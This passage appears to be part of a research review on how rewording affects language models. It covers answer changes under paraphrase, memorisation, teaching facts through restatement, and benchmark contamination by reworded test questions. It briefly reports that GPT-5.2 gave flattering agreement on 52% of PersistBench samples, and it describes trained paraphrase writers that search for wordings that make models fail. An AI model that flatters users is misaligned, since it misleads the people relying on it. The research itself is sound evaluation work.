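If the five paraphrases had failed independently, GPT-5's second figure would have been about 41%. The actual figure is lower, which means that failures cluster on certain questions. A few paraphrases can expose these questions, while the others produce no failures in any wording.

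The training also improved the attack less than the raw failure rates indicate, because part of the increase came from the judge accepting more paraphrases. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B failed 34% of the questions after one paraphrase from an untrained writer and 55% after one from the trained writer. The judge accepted 65% of the untrained writer's paraphrases and 87% of the trained writer's, and a rejected paraphrase could not count as a failure. Per accepted paraphrase, the failure rate rose from roughly 53% to 63%.

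To estimate how often a model will be right for ordinary users, one needs its average accuracy over the wordings they would choose. The worst case across wordings matters when a system must give every user the same answer, or when an opponent is expected to search for a wording that fails. Testing a single paraphrase gives a poor estimate of the worst case. In Thakur and colleagues' data, one version per problem revealed only 30% of the problems on which some version changed the result, while ten versions revealed 93%.

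### Stronger and newer models

The effect of ordinary paraphrases has mostly shrunk as models have improved. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, the mismatch rate fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 from 12.7% to 3.1% on GSM8K (arithmetic) and from 21.8% to 13.9% on SimpleQA (obscure facts). The drop was proportionally much larger for arithmetic.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o paraphrased each question in three ways: by replacing words, by changing the sentence structure, and by rewording it freely. When only the most harmful of the three is counted on each benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 0.4 points, and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, lost 5.7. Six open-weight models lost between 0 and 1.2 points, so small average losses are not limited to the strongest models. Typing errors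 and broken spacing lowered scores more, by up to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 9.3 for GPT-5.

These are changes in accuracy, so many more answers could have changed than the figures show. GPT-5's 26% failure rate on the paraphrases of Yu and colleagues shows that a strong model can still be unreliable when someone searches for a wording that makes it fail.

Reasoning before answering helps with some tasks. It raised Qwen3-32B's worst-case accuracy on MATH-500 from 77% to 94%. But on SimpleQA, where the model can't work out a fact it doesn't know, the mismatch rate rose from 15% to 21%. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), where models scored a robot's behaviour against an instruction, reasoning made GPT-5.1 steadier when the instruction was reworded but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady.

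GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. *PersistBench* (2026) tests when models misuse stored information about a user, and it includes the somewhat newer GPT-5.2. On 50 samples, GPT-5.2's rate of flattering agreement stayed at 52% after paraphrasing, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate of bringing up irrelevant memories rose from 68% to 76%, a net change of four samples.

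*AlienBench* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on a creative task, inventing a creature from another planet. Across six wordings of the request, with ten responses to each new wording, GPT-6 Astra's average novelty score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. Wording evidently still affects what these models write, but the task has no right answer, so the result doesn't show how much wording affects their answers to factual questions.

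### Does a fall in accuracy show memorisation?

Public benchmarks are on the web, so a model may have been trained on their questions. If it memorised the exact wording with the answer, it should do better on the original than on a paraphrase. Some researchers therefore treat a lower score after paraphrasing as evidence of memorisation. Navarro Carranza suggests memorisation as one explanation for the ARC results, though the study did not check whether the questions were in the training data. At least three other things can lower scores or change answers.

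**Faulty or harder paraphrases.** Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on paraphrased GSM8K problems, and each model's average accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points. The 7.6% of paraphrases that people rejected could account for most of that drop if they usually led to answers that the graders marked wrong. GPT-4.1's results support this explanation. It lost only 0.4 points when each problem was scored by its most common result over all wordings, so most problems had a few bad wordings at worst. If the model had depended on memory of the original, it should have done worse on most paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may also make a question easier by rewriting it in more standard language, which could hide a real loss.

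**Rarer wording.** A paraphrase may use words that the model has seen less often, even if it never saw the original question. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, tested this by rewriting questions in common and in rare words. They scored a sentence $x$ of $K$ words by the geometric mean of its word frequencies,

$$f(x) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} w(x_k)\right)^{1/K}$$

where $w(x_k)$ is how often the $k$-th word appears in public text collections. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 versions of each GSM8K problem, and the researchers took the versions with the highest and lowest scores. They kept a pair only if three human annotators all agreed that both versions meant the same as the original, which left 738 pairs out of 1,319 problems.

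| Model | GSM8K, rare words | GSM8K, common words | Commonsense, rare words | Commonsense, common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 88.8% | 75.3% | 77.0% |

A gap of about 8 points on GSM8K is as large as the drops on the ARC test. Neither version is the original question, so memorization of the original's exact wording can't directly explain the gap.

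The size and cause of this effect are uncertain. GSM8K problems use simple language, so the common-word versions may be closer to the originals than the rare-word versions are. The rare-word versions were also about two school grades harder to read. The word frequencies come from public word lists, which only approximate what each model saw in training.

The GSM8K scores are also surprisingly low (GPT-4o scored 94% in the tests by Faghih and colleagues), which suggests that the prompts or the grading reduced accuracy somewhat. More surprisingly, Lu and colleagues found that the models never failed a problem in common words that they had solved in rare words. With hundreds of pairs, a few such failures would be normal. The study makes rare wording a plausible cause of lower accuracy, but other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the 8-point figure.

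A model that is unsure of an answer may change it after any small edit. This explains why rewording can change answers, but it doesn't lower accuracy by itself, because an unsure model should gain about as many correct answers as it loses. A study that rewords only questions the model first got right, however, can record losses but not gains. For example, a model that answers every question correctly 80% of the time, whatever the wording, will fail 20% of the questions selected this way. Yu and colleagues' failure rates involve this kind of selection, so some of those failures may have little to do with the paraphrase.

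A retest baseline, which repeats an identical prompt, would measure part of this instability. *JudgeSense* (2026) makes the same point about models that grade other models' work, since they can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. Thakur and colleagues' test of adding blank space is another useful comparison, because blank space changes neither the meaning nor the words. Models lost 12% of their right answers in that test, even with random sampling switched off.

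### What flips in both directions show

Faghih and colleagues argue that two-way flips count against memorisation as a complete explanation. If GPT-4.1 fails a SimpleQA question in its original wording but succeeds on most paraphrases, memory of the original wording can't have produced the right answers. The table above has 46 such questions.

Those 46 questions provide little evidence about the other 994, however. If a model had memorised some test questions and was unstable on the rest, its answers would still flip in both directions. Whether losses exceed gains is more informative. On SimpleQA they did not, so those data give no sign that GPT-4.1 had an advantage on the original wording. But the paraphrases could have offset such an advantage if they happened to be clearer than the originals.

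The balance of gains and losses also depends on how good the model is. Suppose that a model answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, and that rewording breaks a share $a$ of its right answers and repairs a share $b$ of its wrong ones. Its net loss is

$$pa - (1-p)b = p(a+b) - b$$

which rises in a straight line with $p$ even if $a$ and $b$ are the same for every model. A strong model has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to repair. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 lost 2% of its right answers and repaired 22% of its wrong ones, yet it still came out slightly behind.

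The formula predicts that net losses will correlate almost perfectly with original accuracy even if strong models are no more sensitive to wording than weak ones. This undercuts Thakur and colleagues' conclusion that the best models' scores depend most on wording, which they drew from a correlation of 0.98 across 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, the strong models were steadier. GPT-OSS-20B stayed right on every version of 40% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 6% for Mistral-7B.

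A better test for memorisation compares the public questions with new ones of the same kind and difficulty that the model cannot have seen, paraphrased in the same way. If accuracy falls equally on both sets, the fall is not evidence of memorisation. A larger fall on the public questions would be much better evidence, and where the training data are open, researchers can search them directly. A model whose accuracy doesn't fall may still have been trained on the questions, because training on a question can also help it answer a paraphrase.

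## Teaching facts by restating them

When developers want to add knowledge to a model, a new fact may appear in only one document, in one wording. In experiments with invented facts, models have recited a sentence almost perfectly and still failed to answer a question about it. Restating the fact often fixes this, but how well it works depends on whether the copies differ in wording, sentence order, genre, or the form in which the fact is requested.

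### The biography experiments

When a model answers a question about a real person, the question may have been in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by inventing 100,000 people. Each had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A program wrote six-sentence biographies, choosing from about 50 templates for each fact. In one version, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and in a reworded copy she "came into this world" on that date.

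Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small, 124-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of everyone in the dataset. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, to teach it the question format, and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

With one biography per person, the model could complete the biographies with over 99% accuracy, and it learned the answers used in fine-tuning. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the half of the people left out of fine-tuning. More varied biographies solved this problem, while a larger model and up to 1,350 passes over the biographies did not.

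| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about people left out of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five rewordings, all in the same fixed order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The rise from 9.7% to 96.6% is the best-known evidence for paraphrase augmentation, but rewording accounted for only part of the rise. Shuffling the sentences without rewording them helped more than rewording them in a fixed order.

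Order matters because it determines which facts the model can use to predict the next one. If the employer always comes fifth, the model can predict it from the birth date, city, university and field of study before it, since together these identify the person. It never has to connect the employer with the name. A question supplies only the name, without the other details the model relied on. When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes straight after the name, so the model has to predict it from the name alone.

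Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation with probes, simple classifiers that try to identify a fact from the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer). After training on single biographies, a probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies, a probe identified all six facts almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. Early in the biography, accuracy for the employer was 5.5% with rewording alone and 97% with shuffling alone. Another probe, which saw only the person's name, succeeded on roughly the same data sets as the question test did, so the facts a model could retrieve were the ones it had linked to the name.

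Paraphrasing some facts can also help a model answer questions about facts that were not paraphrased. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people to the training data, each with five reworded, shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Mixing questions about half the people into pretraining also worked. Accuracy on the other half was 86.6% with a single biography per person.

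This may be why models already trained on web text, which describes many people in many ways, fail less badly. In *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models on biographies of 1,000 invented people. After fine-tuning on questions about half of them, Llama 2 7B answered 89.6% of questions about the other half when each person had one biography, and 94.2% when each had three versions. The smaller Qwen 2 1.5B scored 52.8% and 54.5%. A thousand people are easier to memorise than 100,000, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, the 9.7% figure is probably a poor guide to how an ordinary pretrained model would perform.

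The biographies have become a standard tool for studying memory. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts them so that no fact follows from another and a right answer has to come from recall rather than reasoning. The training data for the Hubble models, which were built for research on memorisation, also includes paraphrased biographies.

### Retrieving a fact through a new request form

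Before fine-tuning on questions, Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model correctly answered 7.1% of questions about people with one biography each. Fine-tuning raised this to 52.8% for people the fine-tuning questions never mentioned. The model must already have stored many of those facts but been unable to retrieve them when asked.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this separation directly. They use "request form" to mean the format of a prompt that asks for a fact. "The capital of X is" and "- Capital of X:" are two request forms for the same fact. If a model succeeds with one and fails with the other, it may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may not have learned to retrieve facts through the form it failed with. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the fact and how to retrieve it through a given form at the same time, so it can't show which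 explanation is right.

Jang and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean university, therefore trained models in two stages. In the first, two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy trained only on statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other got the same facts in five forms: the statement, a label with a value ("Capital of A: B."), a question, a short dialogue and a command. Both copies trained on the same amount of text. In the second stage, both trained on the same text about 1,000 new countries, with every fact written as a statement, so any difference in how they retrieved the new facts must come from the first stage.

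The table gives the share of new capitals that each copy produced, averaged over eight training runs.

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
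| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Both copies had learned the new facts equally well, judging by the first row and the probabilities they gave to the right answers. The first copy still scored 0.0% on the list form in the last row, even after four times as much training on the statements. It had learned the facts but could not retrieve them in that form.

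However, the list form is barely new, since it differs from one of the five training forms, "Capital of A: B.", by little more than a dash. Results improved far less for "X's capital is" and "X capital:", the two requests that shared no pair of neighbouring tokens with any training form. The copy trained on five forms thus became better at retrieving facts mainly when the request closely resembled those forms, and only slightly better otherwise.

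The model had learned something that did not depend on particular facts. It later retrieved 90.0% of the new capitals through the list form when the first stage had taught currencies instead of capitals, and still retrieved 63.9% when that stage had taught capitals with the wrong countries.

The model could answer many requests about new facts after training on only a small share of them written as requests. In another version of the experiment, Jang and colleagues wrote 5% of the new facts (about 50 countries) in the five request forms and the rest as statements, then tested only countries that had appeared solely in statements. Accuracy on the list form was 38.1%, compared with 0.3% when the same share of facts appeared as reworded statements instead, so rewording was almost useless for this purpose. With 20% of facts in request forms, accuracy reached 74.4%. The comparison covers only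 requests that end in a colon, and Jang and colleagues did not test larger shares of reworded statements.

### The hidden state before the answer

Accuracy depended mostly on the last few words of the request. For models trained only on statements, changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. Across 16 requests, average accuracy was 2% when only the last token before the answer matched the training sentence, 42% when the last two matched, 59% when the last three matched and 97% when the last four matched. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before a request did not change which forms worked.

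Jang and colleagues therefore looked at the hidden state at the last token before the answer, which they call the context state. They ran the failing list request but replaced its context state, in one of the early layers, with the state from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. Putting the list request's state into the statement reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. A random state of the same size did not restore any accuracy.

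A replacement state taken from a request about a different country restored 95.1% of answers, and one from a request about a currency restored 94.6%, so the state did not simply carry the answer with it. The state seems to signal that the model should now produce the stored fact, while the country's name in the request determines which fact.

The final word alone explains part of this result. At the first layer, swapping the state is the same as replacing the colon with "is". At layer 4, where Jang and colleagues measured the figures above, a state from "The weather today is", which mentions no country, still restored 73.4% of answers. By layer 6, the final word was no longer enough. A state from the weather sentence restored only 1.8% of answers, while a state from another country's request restored about 70%.

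The context state also matters while the model is learning. During the second stage, Jang and colleagues left the training sentences unchanged but nudged the context state towards the states that other request forms produce. They then tested the model without nudging. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a request they had not used to calculate the nudge, rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, compared with 10.0% after random nudges of the same size. Varying the model's internal state in the right directions can therefore give some of the benefit of varying the text.

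These results come from small models and simple facts, and some models depend less on restatement. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, retrieved 60.3% of the new capitals through the list form after training on statements alone. The gap may be smaller for models fine-tuned to follow instructions, because they have already been trained on many request forms, but the study did not include any.

### Auxiliary views compared with paraphrases

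A scientific paper is harder to learn than the name of a capital city because it contains an argument whose parts depend on one another. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 36 documents of three types: computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports. All were newer than the models' training data. A language model restated each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and an online question-and-answer exchange. Developers also use texts in several genres to teach a model its own values.

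Lee and colleagues gave every condition the same number of tokens about the documents, because an auxiliary view adds text as well as variety and would otherwise have an advantage. Adding views therefore meant repeating the original and its paraphrases less often. They tested recall with statements from the documents, and inference with questions that required combining several statements.

The results below are for OLMo-2 7B in the setting closest to real pretraining. Lee and colleagues resumed the model's original training partway through and inserted the documents for 100 steps. Both tests were multiple choice.

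| Text about the documents | Recall | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, nine paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases gave almost no improvement over repetition, while auxiliary views improved both recall and inference scores. Adding views to paraphrases raised recall by about 126 questions out of 4,515, which is too many to attribute to chance changes in individual answers. It raised inference by only about 24 out of 322, which would be significant under McNemar's test unless more than 150 answers had changed between right and wrong. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because all the questions are based on only 36 documents.

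The recall result is more surprising because the answers were phrases from the original document, which the model saw less often or not at all. Training on views alone made the exact phrases less probable when the model had to complete a sentence (average log-probability −11.99, against −10.33 with paraphrases). Yet the same model chose the right answer more often than any other, so it had learned less of the document's wording but more of its content.

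The advantage was small at 1 billion parameters, became noticeable at 7 billion and kept growing up to 32 billion, the largest size tested. Adding views also helped five other models on nearly every measure. The views did not have to come from a strong model. Across eleven generator set-ups, recall accuracy stayed between 38.5% and 40.5%, against 37.7% for paraphrases, and larger generators did no better. This makes it unlikely that the views help mainly by passing on a stronger model's knowledge.

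A further objection to the inference gain is that a view can spell out a conclusion the original leaves to the reader, so the model only has to remember it. In the paper's example, an inference question asks which quantity a method no longer needs to estimate, and the sample question-and-answer view explains why that quantity cancels out. Lee and colleagues found that the answer phrases appeared less often in the views than in the original or the paraphrases. That rules out simple copying of phrases, but a view can explain a conclusion without repeating the phrase more often. Auxiliary views clearly help with inference questions, but part of the gain may come from views that already state the conclusions being tested.

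These results fit what Niklaus and colleagues found for web text, where tutorials and word problems were more useful than encyclopedia-style paraphrases.

### When paraphrases help

Earlier studies disagree about whether paraphrases help. Allen-Zhu and Li found large gains, but Chang and colleagues, in 2024 work that Lee and colleagues discuss, found that paraphrases made factual learning worse. Lee and colleagues propose that the difference comes from batch size, the number of texts a model processes before each weight update.

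In their experiments, the documents took up a fixed part of each batch, and general text filled the rest. With a batch size of 64, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the repeated original got better at inference for about 20 exposures. It then got sharply worse because it was overfitting to the exact text. With nine paraphrases, it kept improving until about 40 exposures. Larger batches contain more general text, which also limits overfitting. At a batch size of 256, the repeated original did nearly as well as the paraphrases on inference, and for two model sizes it did better on recall. At 1,024, paraphrases made no consistent difference, as the table above shows.

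Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 texts with 2,048 tokens each. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 texts with 512 tokens each, or about 85 times fewer tokens per batch. The two studies are therefore at opposite ends of the range, as they must be for the explanation to hold.

The studies also differ in more than batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from scratch only on biographies, repeated the texts hundreds of times, and tested the model only after fine-tuning it on questions. Much of their gain also came from shuffling, which changes what the model can use to predict a fact and has no obvious connection with batch size. Lee and colleagues compared batch sizes on only six documents. A better test would be to repeat the biography experiment with several batch sizes and measure the effects of rewording and shuffling separately.

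Two substitutes for written paraphrases give the overfitting explanation some support. Zhu and colleagues kept the wording of each biography and changed only its format, adding quotation marks, asterisks, indents or extra spaces. This raised Qwen 2 1.5B's accuracy from 7.1% to 24.3%, about as much as two additional wordings did (24.9%). Combining wordings with format changes gave 54.9%, so they are not interchangeable. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when they also used a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly with little harm. An older form of augmentation, randomly inserting, deleting and swapping words, reduced accuracy to zero, probably because it damaged the facts.

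Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Paraphrasing*, trained small add-on modules to disturb a model's hidden states roughly as real paraphrases do, leaving the text itself unchanged. They switched the modules on while the model learned new documents and removed them afterwards. On simple documents made from the SQuAD question set, answers scored 76.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones after plain fine-tuning, 80.5 with written paraphrases and 84.5 with this learned noise. Learned noise also scored higher than paraphrases on one of the other two data sets and about the same on the other. Random noise helped less, and combining paraphrases with learned noise helped more than paraphrases alone.

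The noise worked best in early layers, where a model is still processing the words of its input. Jang and colleagues similarly found that changing an early layer was enough to alter what the model could later retrieve. Some of the benefit of paraphrases therefore seems to come from making the model's internal input less predictable, which noise can do without new sentences.

### Adding facts one after another

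Developers may also want to update a model repeatedly, and new facts could displace earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. The repeated condition used the same statement many times in two formats. The varied condition used 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a scenario, and contrasts with ordinary knowledge.

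New questions then tested whether the model could recall the fact, apply it or combine it with other knowledge. For example, a model asked whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen should answer that the cold would melt the container. Answers passed lenient grading if they stated the fact, even without answering the question, but passed strict grading only if they reached the right conclusion. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones for models taught with repeated statements, so these models could often recite a fact that they failed to use. The gap was 3 to 4 points for models taught with varied examples.

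The varied examples included worked consequences, which may have resembled the test questions. O'Neill and colleagues therefore ran a version with 24 different recall questions and restatements but no worked consequences. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Because this set mixed questions with restatements, the result does not show whether restatements alone would be enough.

Models that learned 20 facts in a row from repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

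Several other changes made little or no difference:

- **More repetition.** Eight times as many training steps on the repeated statement brought no consistent improvement on questions that required using the fact.
- **Separating the updates.** Pushing each update to change the weights in a different direction from earlier ones gave 46.7% on questions about applying or combining earlier facts, against 44.4% without it.
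- **Varying the earlier fact.** In a separate test with ten later facts, a fact's own training examples had no clear effect on how well it survived. Retention was 9.0% and 7.8% when the later facts were repeated statements, and 47.8% and 44.2% when they were varied. In each pair, the lower figure is for a fact that had itself been taught with varied examples.

Varied examples thus seem to protect older facts by making each new update less damaging. This may have little to do with content, because training repeatedly on one sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on a small set of general tests fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after 20 facts.

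A model that can no longer produce a fact may still retain some of what it learned. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact, but kept a median of 69% of the probability increase that training had given the statement of that fact. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. This looks more like a failure of retrieval than complete erasure, although a raised probability for one sentence doesn't prove that the model could be made to use the fact again.

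### Storing, retrieving and reasoning

The experiments distinguish storing a fact from retrieving it when asked in a new way and from reasoning with it. A model can store a fact, in the sense of being able to recite it, from repetitions of a single statement. Rewording and especially reordering help the model associate the fact with the name that a question will mention. Practice with several forms of request, even about other facts, helps the model retrieve the fact when asked in similar forms. Auxiliary views and varied examples have given the best results for reasoning so far, but reasoning can fail even when retrieval is nearly perfect.

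The clearest evidence of that failure comes from another part of *Physics of Language Models*, also from 2023. Allen-Zhu and Li started with a model trained on five reworded, shuffled biographies per person. It could give almost everyone's birth date. They then fine-tuned it to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After 10,000 examples, it was right 75.9% of the time for people not in those examples, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model had learned to write down the month before answering, it was right 94.2% of the time.

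Comparisons were harder still. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each field of study an arbitrary rank and asked which of two people had the higher-ranked field. After 50,000 training examples, the model scored 53.9%, barely better than chance, but it scored 99.6% when it first wrote down both fields. More paraphrases could hardly have helped, since the model already retrieved the fields with 98% accuracy. It needed to write down the retrieved facts to work with them, which models that reason in writing before they answer can routinely do. The Qwen3 models of O'Neill and colleagues could also reply in full sentences and had learned to reason in pretraining, which may be why varied examples were enough for them.

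*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) describes a similar gap for personal facts. With a small set of extra weights trained separately on each user's details, a model recalled those details almost perfectly but was much worse at answering indirect questions, such as where the user should go for a heart check-up. The paper proposes a rival to this method.

Models cannot answer some questions about a fact even when their training data restates it heavily. Allen-Zhu and Li gave their model a person's birth date, birth city, university, field, employer and place of work, and asked for the first name. Accuracy was close to zero with every combination of rewording and shuffling they tried, even when training included such questions about other people. Berglund and colleagues independently found the same problem and named it the reversal curse: a model that learns "A is B" does not thereby learn "B is A".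 GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry in 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next one 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time.

The cause is the order of information in the training text. In every version of the biographies, the name came before the facts, so the model never had to predict a name from the facts. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li put the name after some of the facts. "The person born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 is Anya Briar Forger" is a correct rewording of the original facts, but a rewriting model that keeps the usual order will not produce it unless prompted to change the order.

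## Reworded test questions in training data

Questions from public benchmarks often end up in training data, sometimes reworded. Researchers call this contamination and usually worry about it because it inflates scores. It is also a natural experiment on what models learn from a text, because a model that does better on a test question after training on a reworded version has learned more than the exact wording it saw. Accidental contamination provides no uncontaminated model for comparison, so most researchers deliberately contaminate one model and compare it with another that they don't contaminate.

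A model that does better on a test question after training on a reworded version may have learned the answer to that question, a method that works for similar questions, or only the format of the test. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind helps to distinguish these possibilities.

### Training on rephrased benchmarks

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early experiment in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They used a language model to reword the test questions of MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. For HumanEval, the model changed the code's style, variable names and implementation. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 or CodeLlama on the reworded versions and tested it on the originals.

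| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded test | After training on exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 82.0% | 100% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 86.7% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% | 100% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9% | 67.7% | 100% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% | 100% |

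The larger models' scores were similar to GPT-4's. The gain was smaller when the training text differed more from the test. On MMLU, the smaller Llama model scored 88.5% when Yang and colleagues reworded only the questions, 82.0% when they reworded the answer options too, and 74.3% when they translated everything into Chinese. Training the smaller CodeLlama on solutions written in C instead of Python raised its HumanEval score only to 45.7%.

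These models had clearly learned more than the exact wording, but Yang and colleagues did not test them on new questions. After 16 passes over the reworded MMLU questions, a model could reach such scores by remembering each answer and recognising the question it belongs to.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, re-analysed models that Dekoninck and colleagues had deliberately contaminated in 2024, including eight versions of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on paraphrased test questions. They compared accuracy on those paraphrases, on the original questions, and on newly generated questions of the same kind. Because one set may be harder than another, they subtracted the gap that an uncontaminated model showed between the sets. Paraphrasing HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, lowered even uncontaminated models' accuracy by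 about 21 points.

The eight models did 9 points better on the paraphrases than on the originals, and 33 points better on the paraphrases than on the new questions. If both gaps are relative to the same clean model, they did about 24 points better on the originals than on new questions. Nearly three quarters of their advantage on these particular questions thus survived the return to the original wording. The rest depended on the wording they had trained on. (The calculation leaves out any improvement that was equal on all three sets.)

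Models trained on reworded test questions can escape a common check for contamination. *SPENCE* (2026), for example, tests whether accuracy falls as paraphrases move further from the original, which it treats as a possible sign of memorisation. When Xiao and Cheng compared originals with paraphrases, they flagged most of the models trained on the exact test set but none of the eight trained on paraphrases.

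### Conflicting results

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, found no gain from training on paraphrased test questions. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text with MMLU questions and invented biographies inserted. Each item appeared between 1 and 256 times, in a different paraphrase each time. Both models scored at chance on the original MMLU questions.

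The results were different for the biographies. When the prompt included every detail about a person except one, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases picked the missing detail from a list of candidates 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. When the prompt included only the name, the paraphrase-trained model did better than the model trained on exact copies, at least for people whose biographies had appeared many times. The smaller model could not write out the details itself.

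Pretraining on reworded test questions can raise benchmark scores. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens that included reworded questions from MMLU and ARC. At one level of contamination, accuracy on the easy part of ARC rose by about 5 points. Scores also rose when the test placed each question in a different template, a story about a professor's lecture. The questions seem to have kept the wording used in training, so this is evidence of transfer to a new template, not to the original wording.

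Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CONTAMINATION DETECTION FOR VLMs USING MULTI-MODAL SEMANTIC PERTURBATIONS*, studied models that answer questions about images. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions of two multiple-choice benchmarks, RealWorldQA and MMStar, and fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the paraphrased versions. They then tested it on the original questions and images, and again with images altered to make a different option correct, for instance by changing the number on a speed-limit sign.

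The table shows accuracy after three passes over the paraphrased questions. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, while the fuller method updates the language model itself and the layers that connect it to the image.

| Test | Clean model | LoRA | Fuller fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA, original images | 52.1% | 59.1% | 63.6% |
| RealWorldQA, altered images | 56.4% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
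| MMStar, original images | 37.8% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| MMStar, altered images | 69.3% | 40.8% | 58.0% |

The clean model did better on the altered images, probably because the alteration often made the important object easier to see. The fine-tuned models did much worse than the clean model. They kept giving the old answers after the right answer had changed, which is over-invariance by the two-sided test described earlier.

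The gain on the original questions is also weaker evidence about wording than it appears. Park and colleagues paraphrased only the questions, so the models had seen the test images during training. A model could have learned to link each image with an answer and made little use of the question.

Wei and colleagues found something similar in text. WinoGrande, a test of which person or thing a sentence refers to, comes in pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Models trained on one did worse on the other sentence in the pair than on sentences unrelated to their training.

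### What might explain the conflict?

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Starting model | Training on reworded questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2, already pretrained | Fine-tuning, 16 passes for MMLU | Large gains on the originals |
| Park and colleagues | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, already trained | Fine-tuning, 1 to 3 passes | No gain to 25 points on the originals |
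| Sander and colleagues | None (1 billion parameters) | Inserted into pretraining | About 5 points on ARC-Easy at one dose |
| Wei and colleagues | None (1 and 8 billion parameters) | Inserted into pretraining, up to 256 paraphrases of each | Chance on the original MMLU questions |

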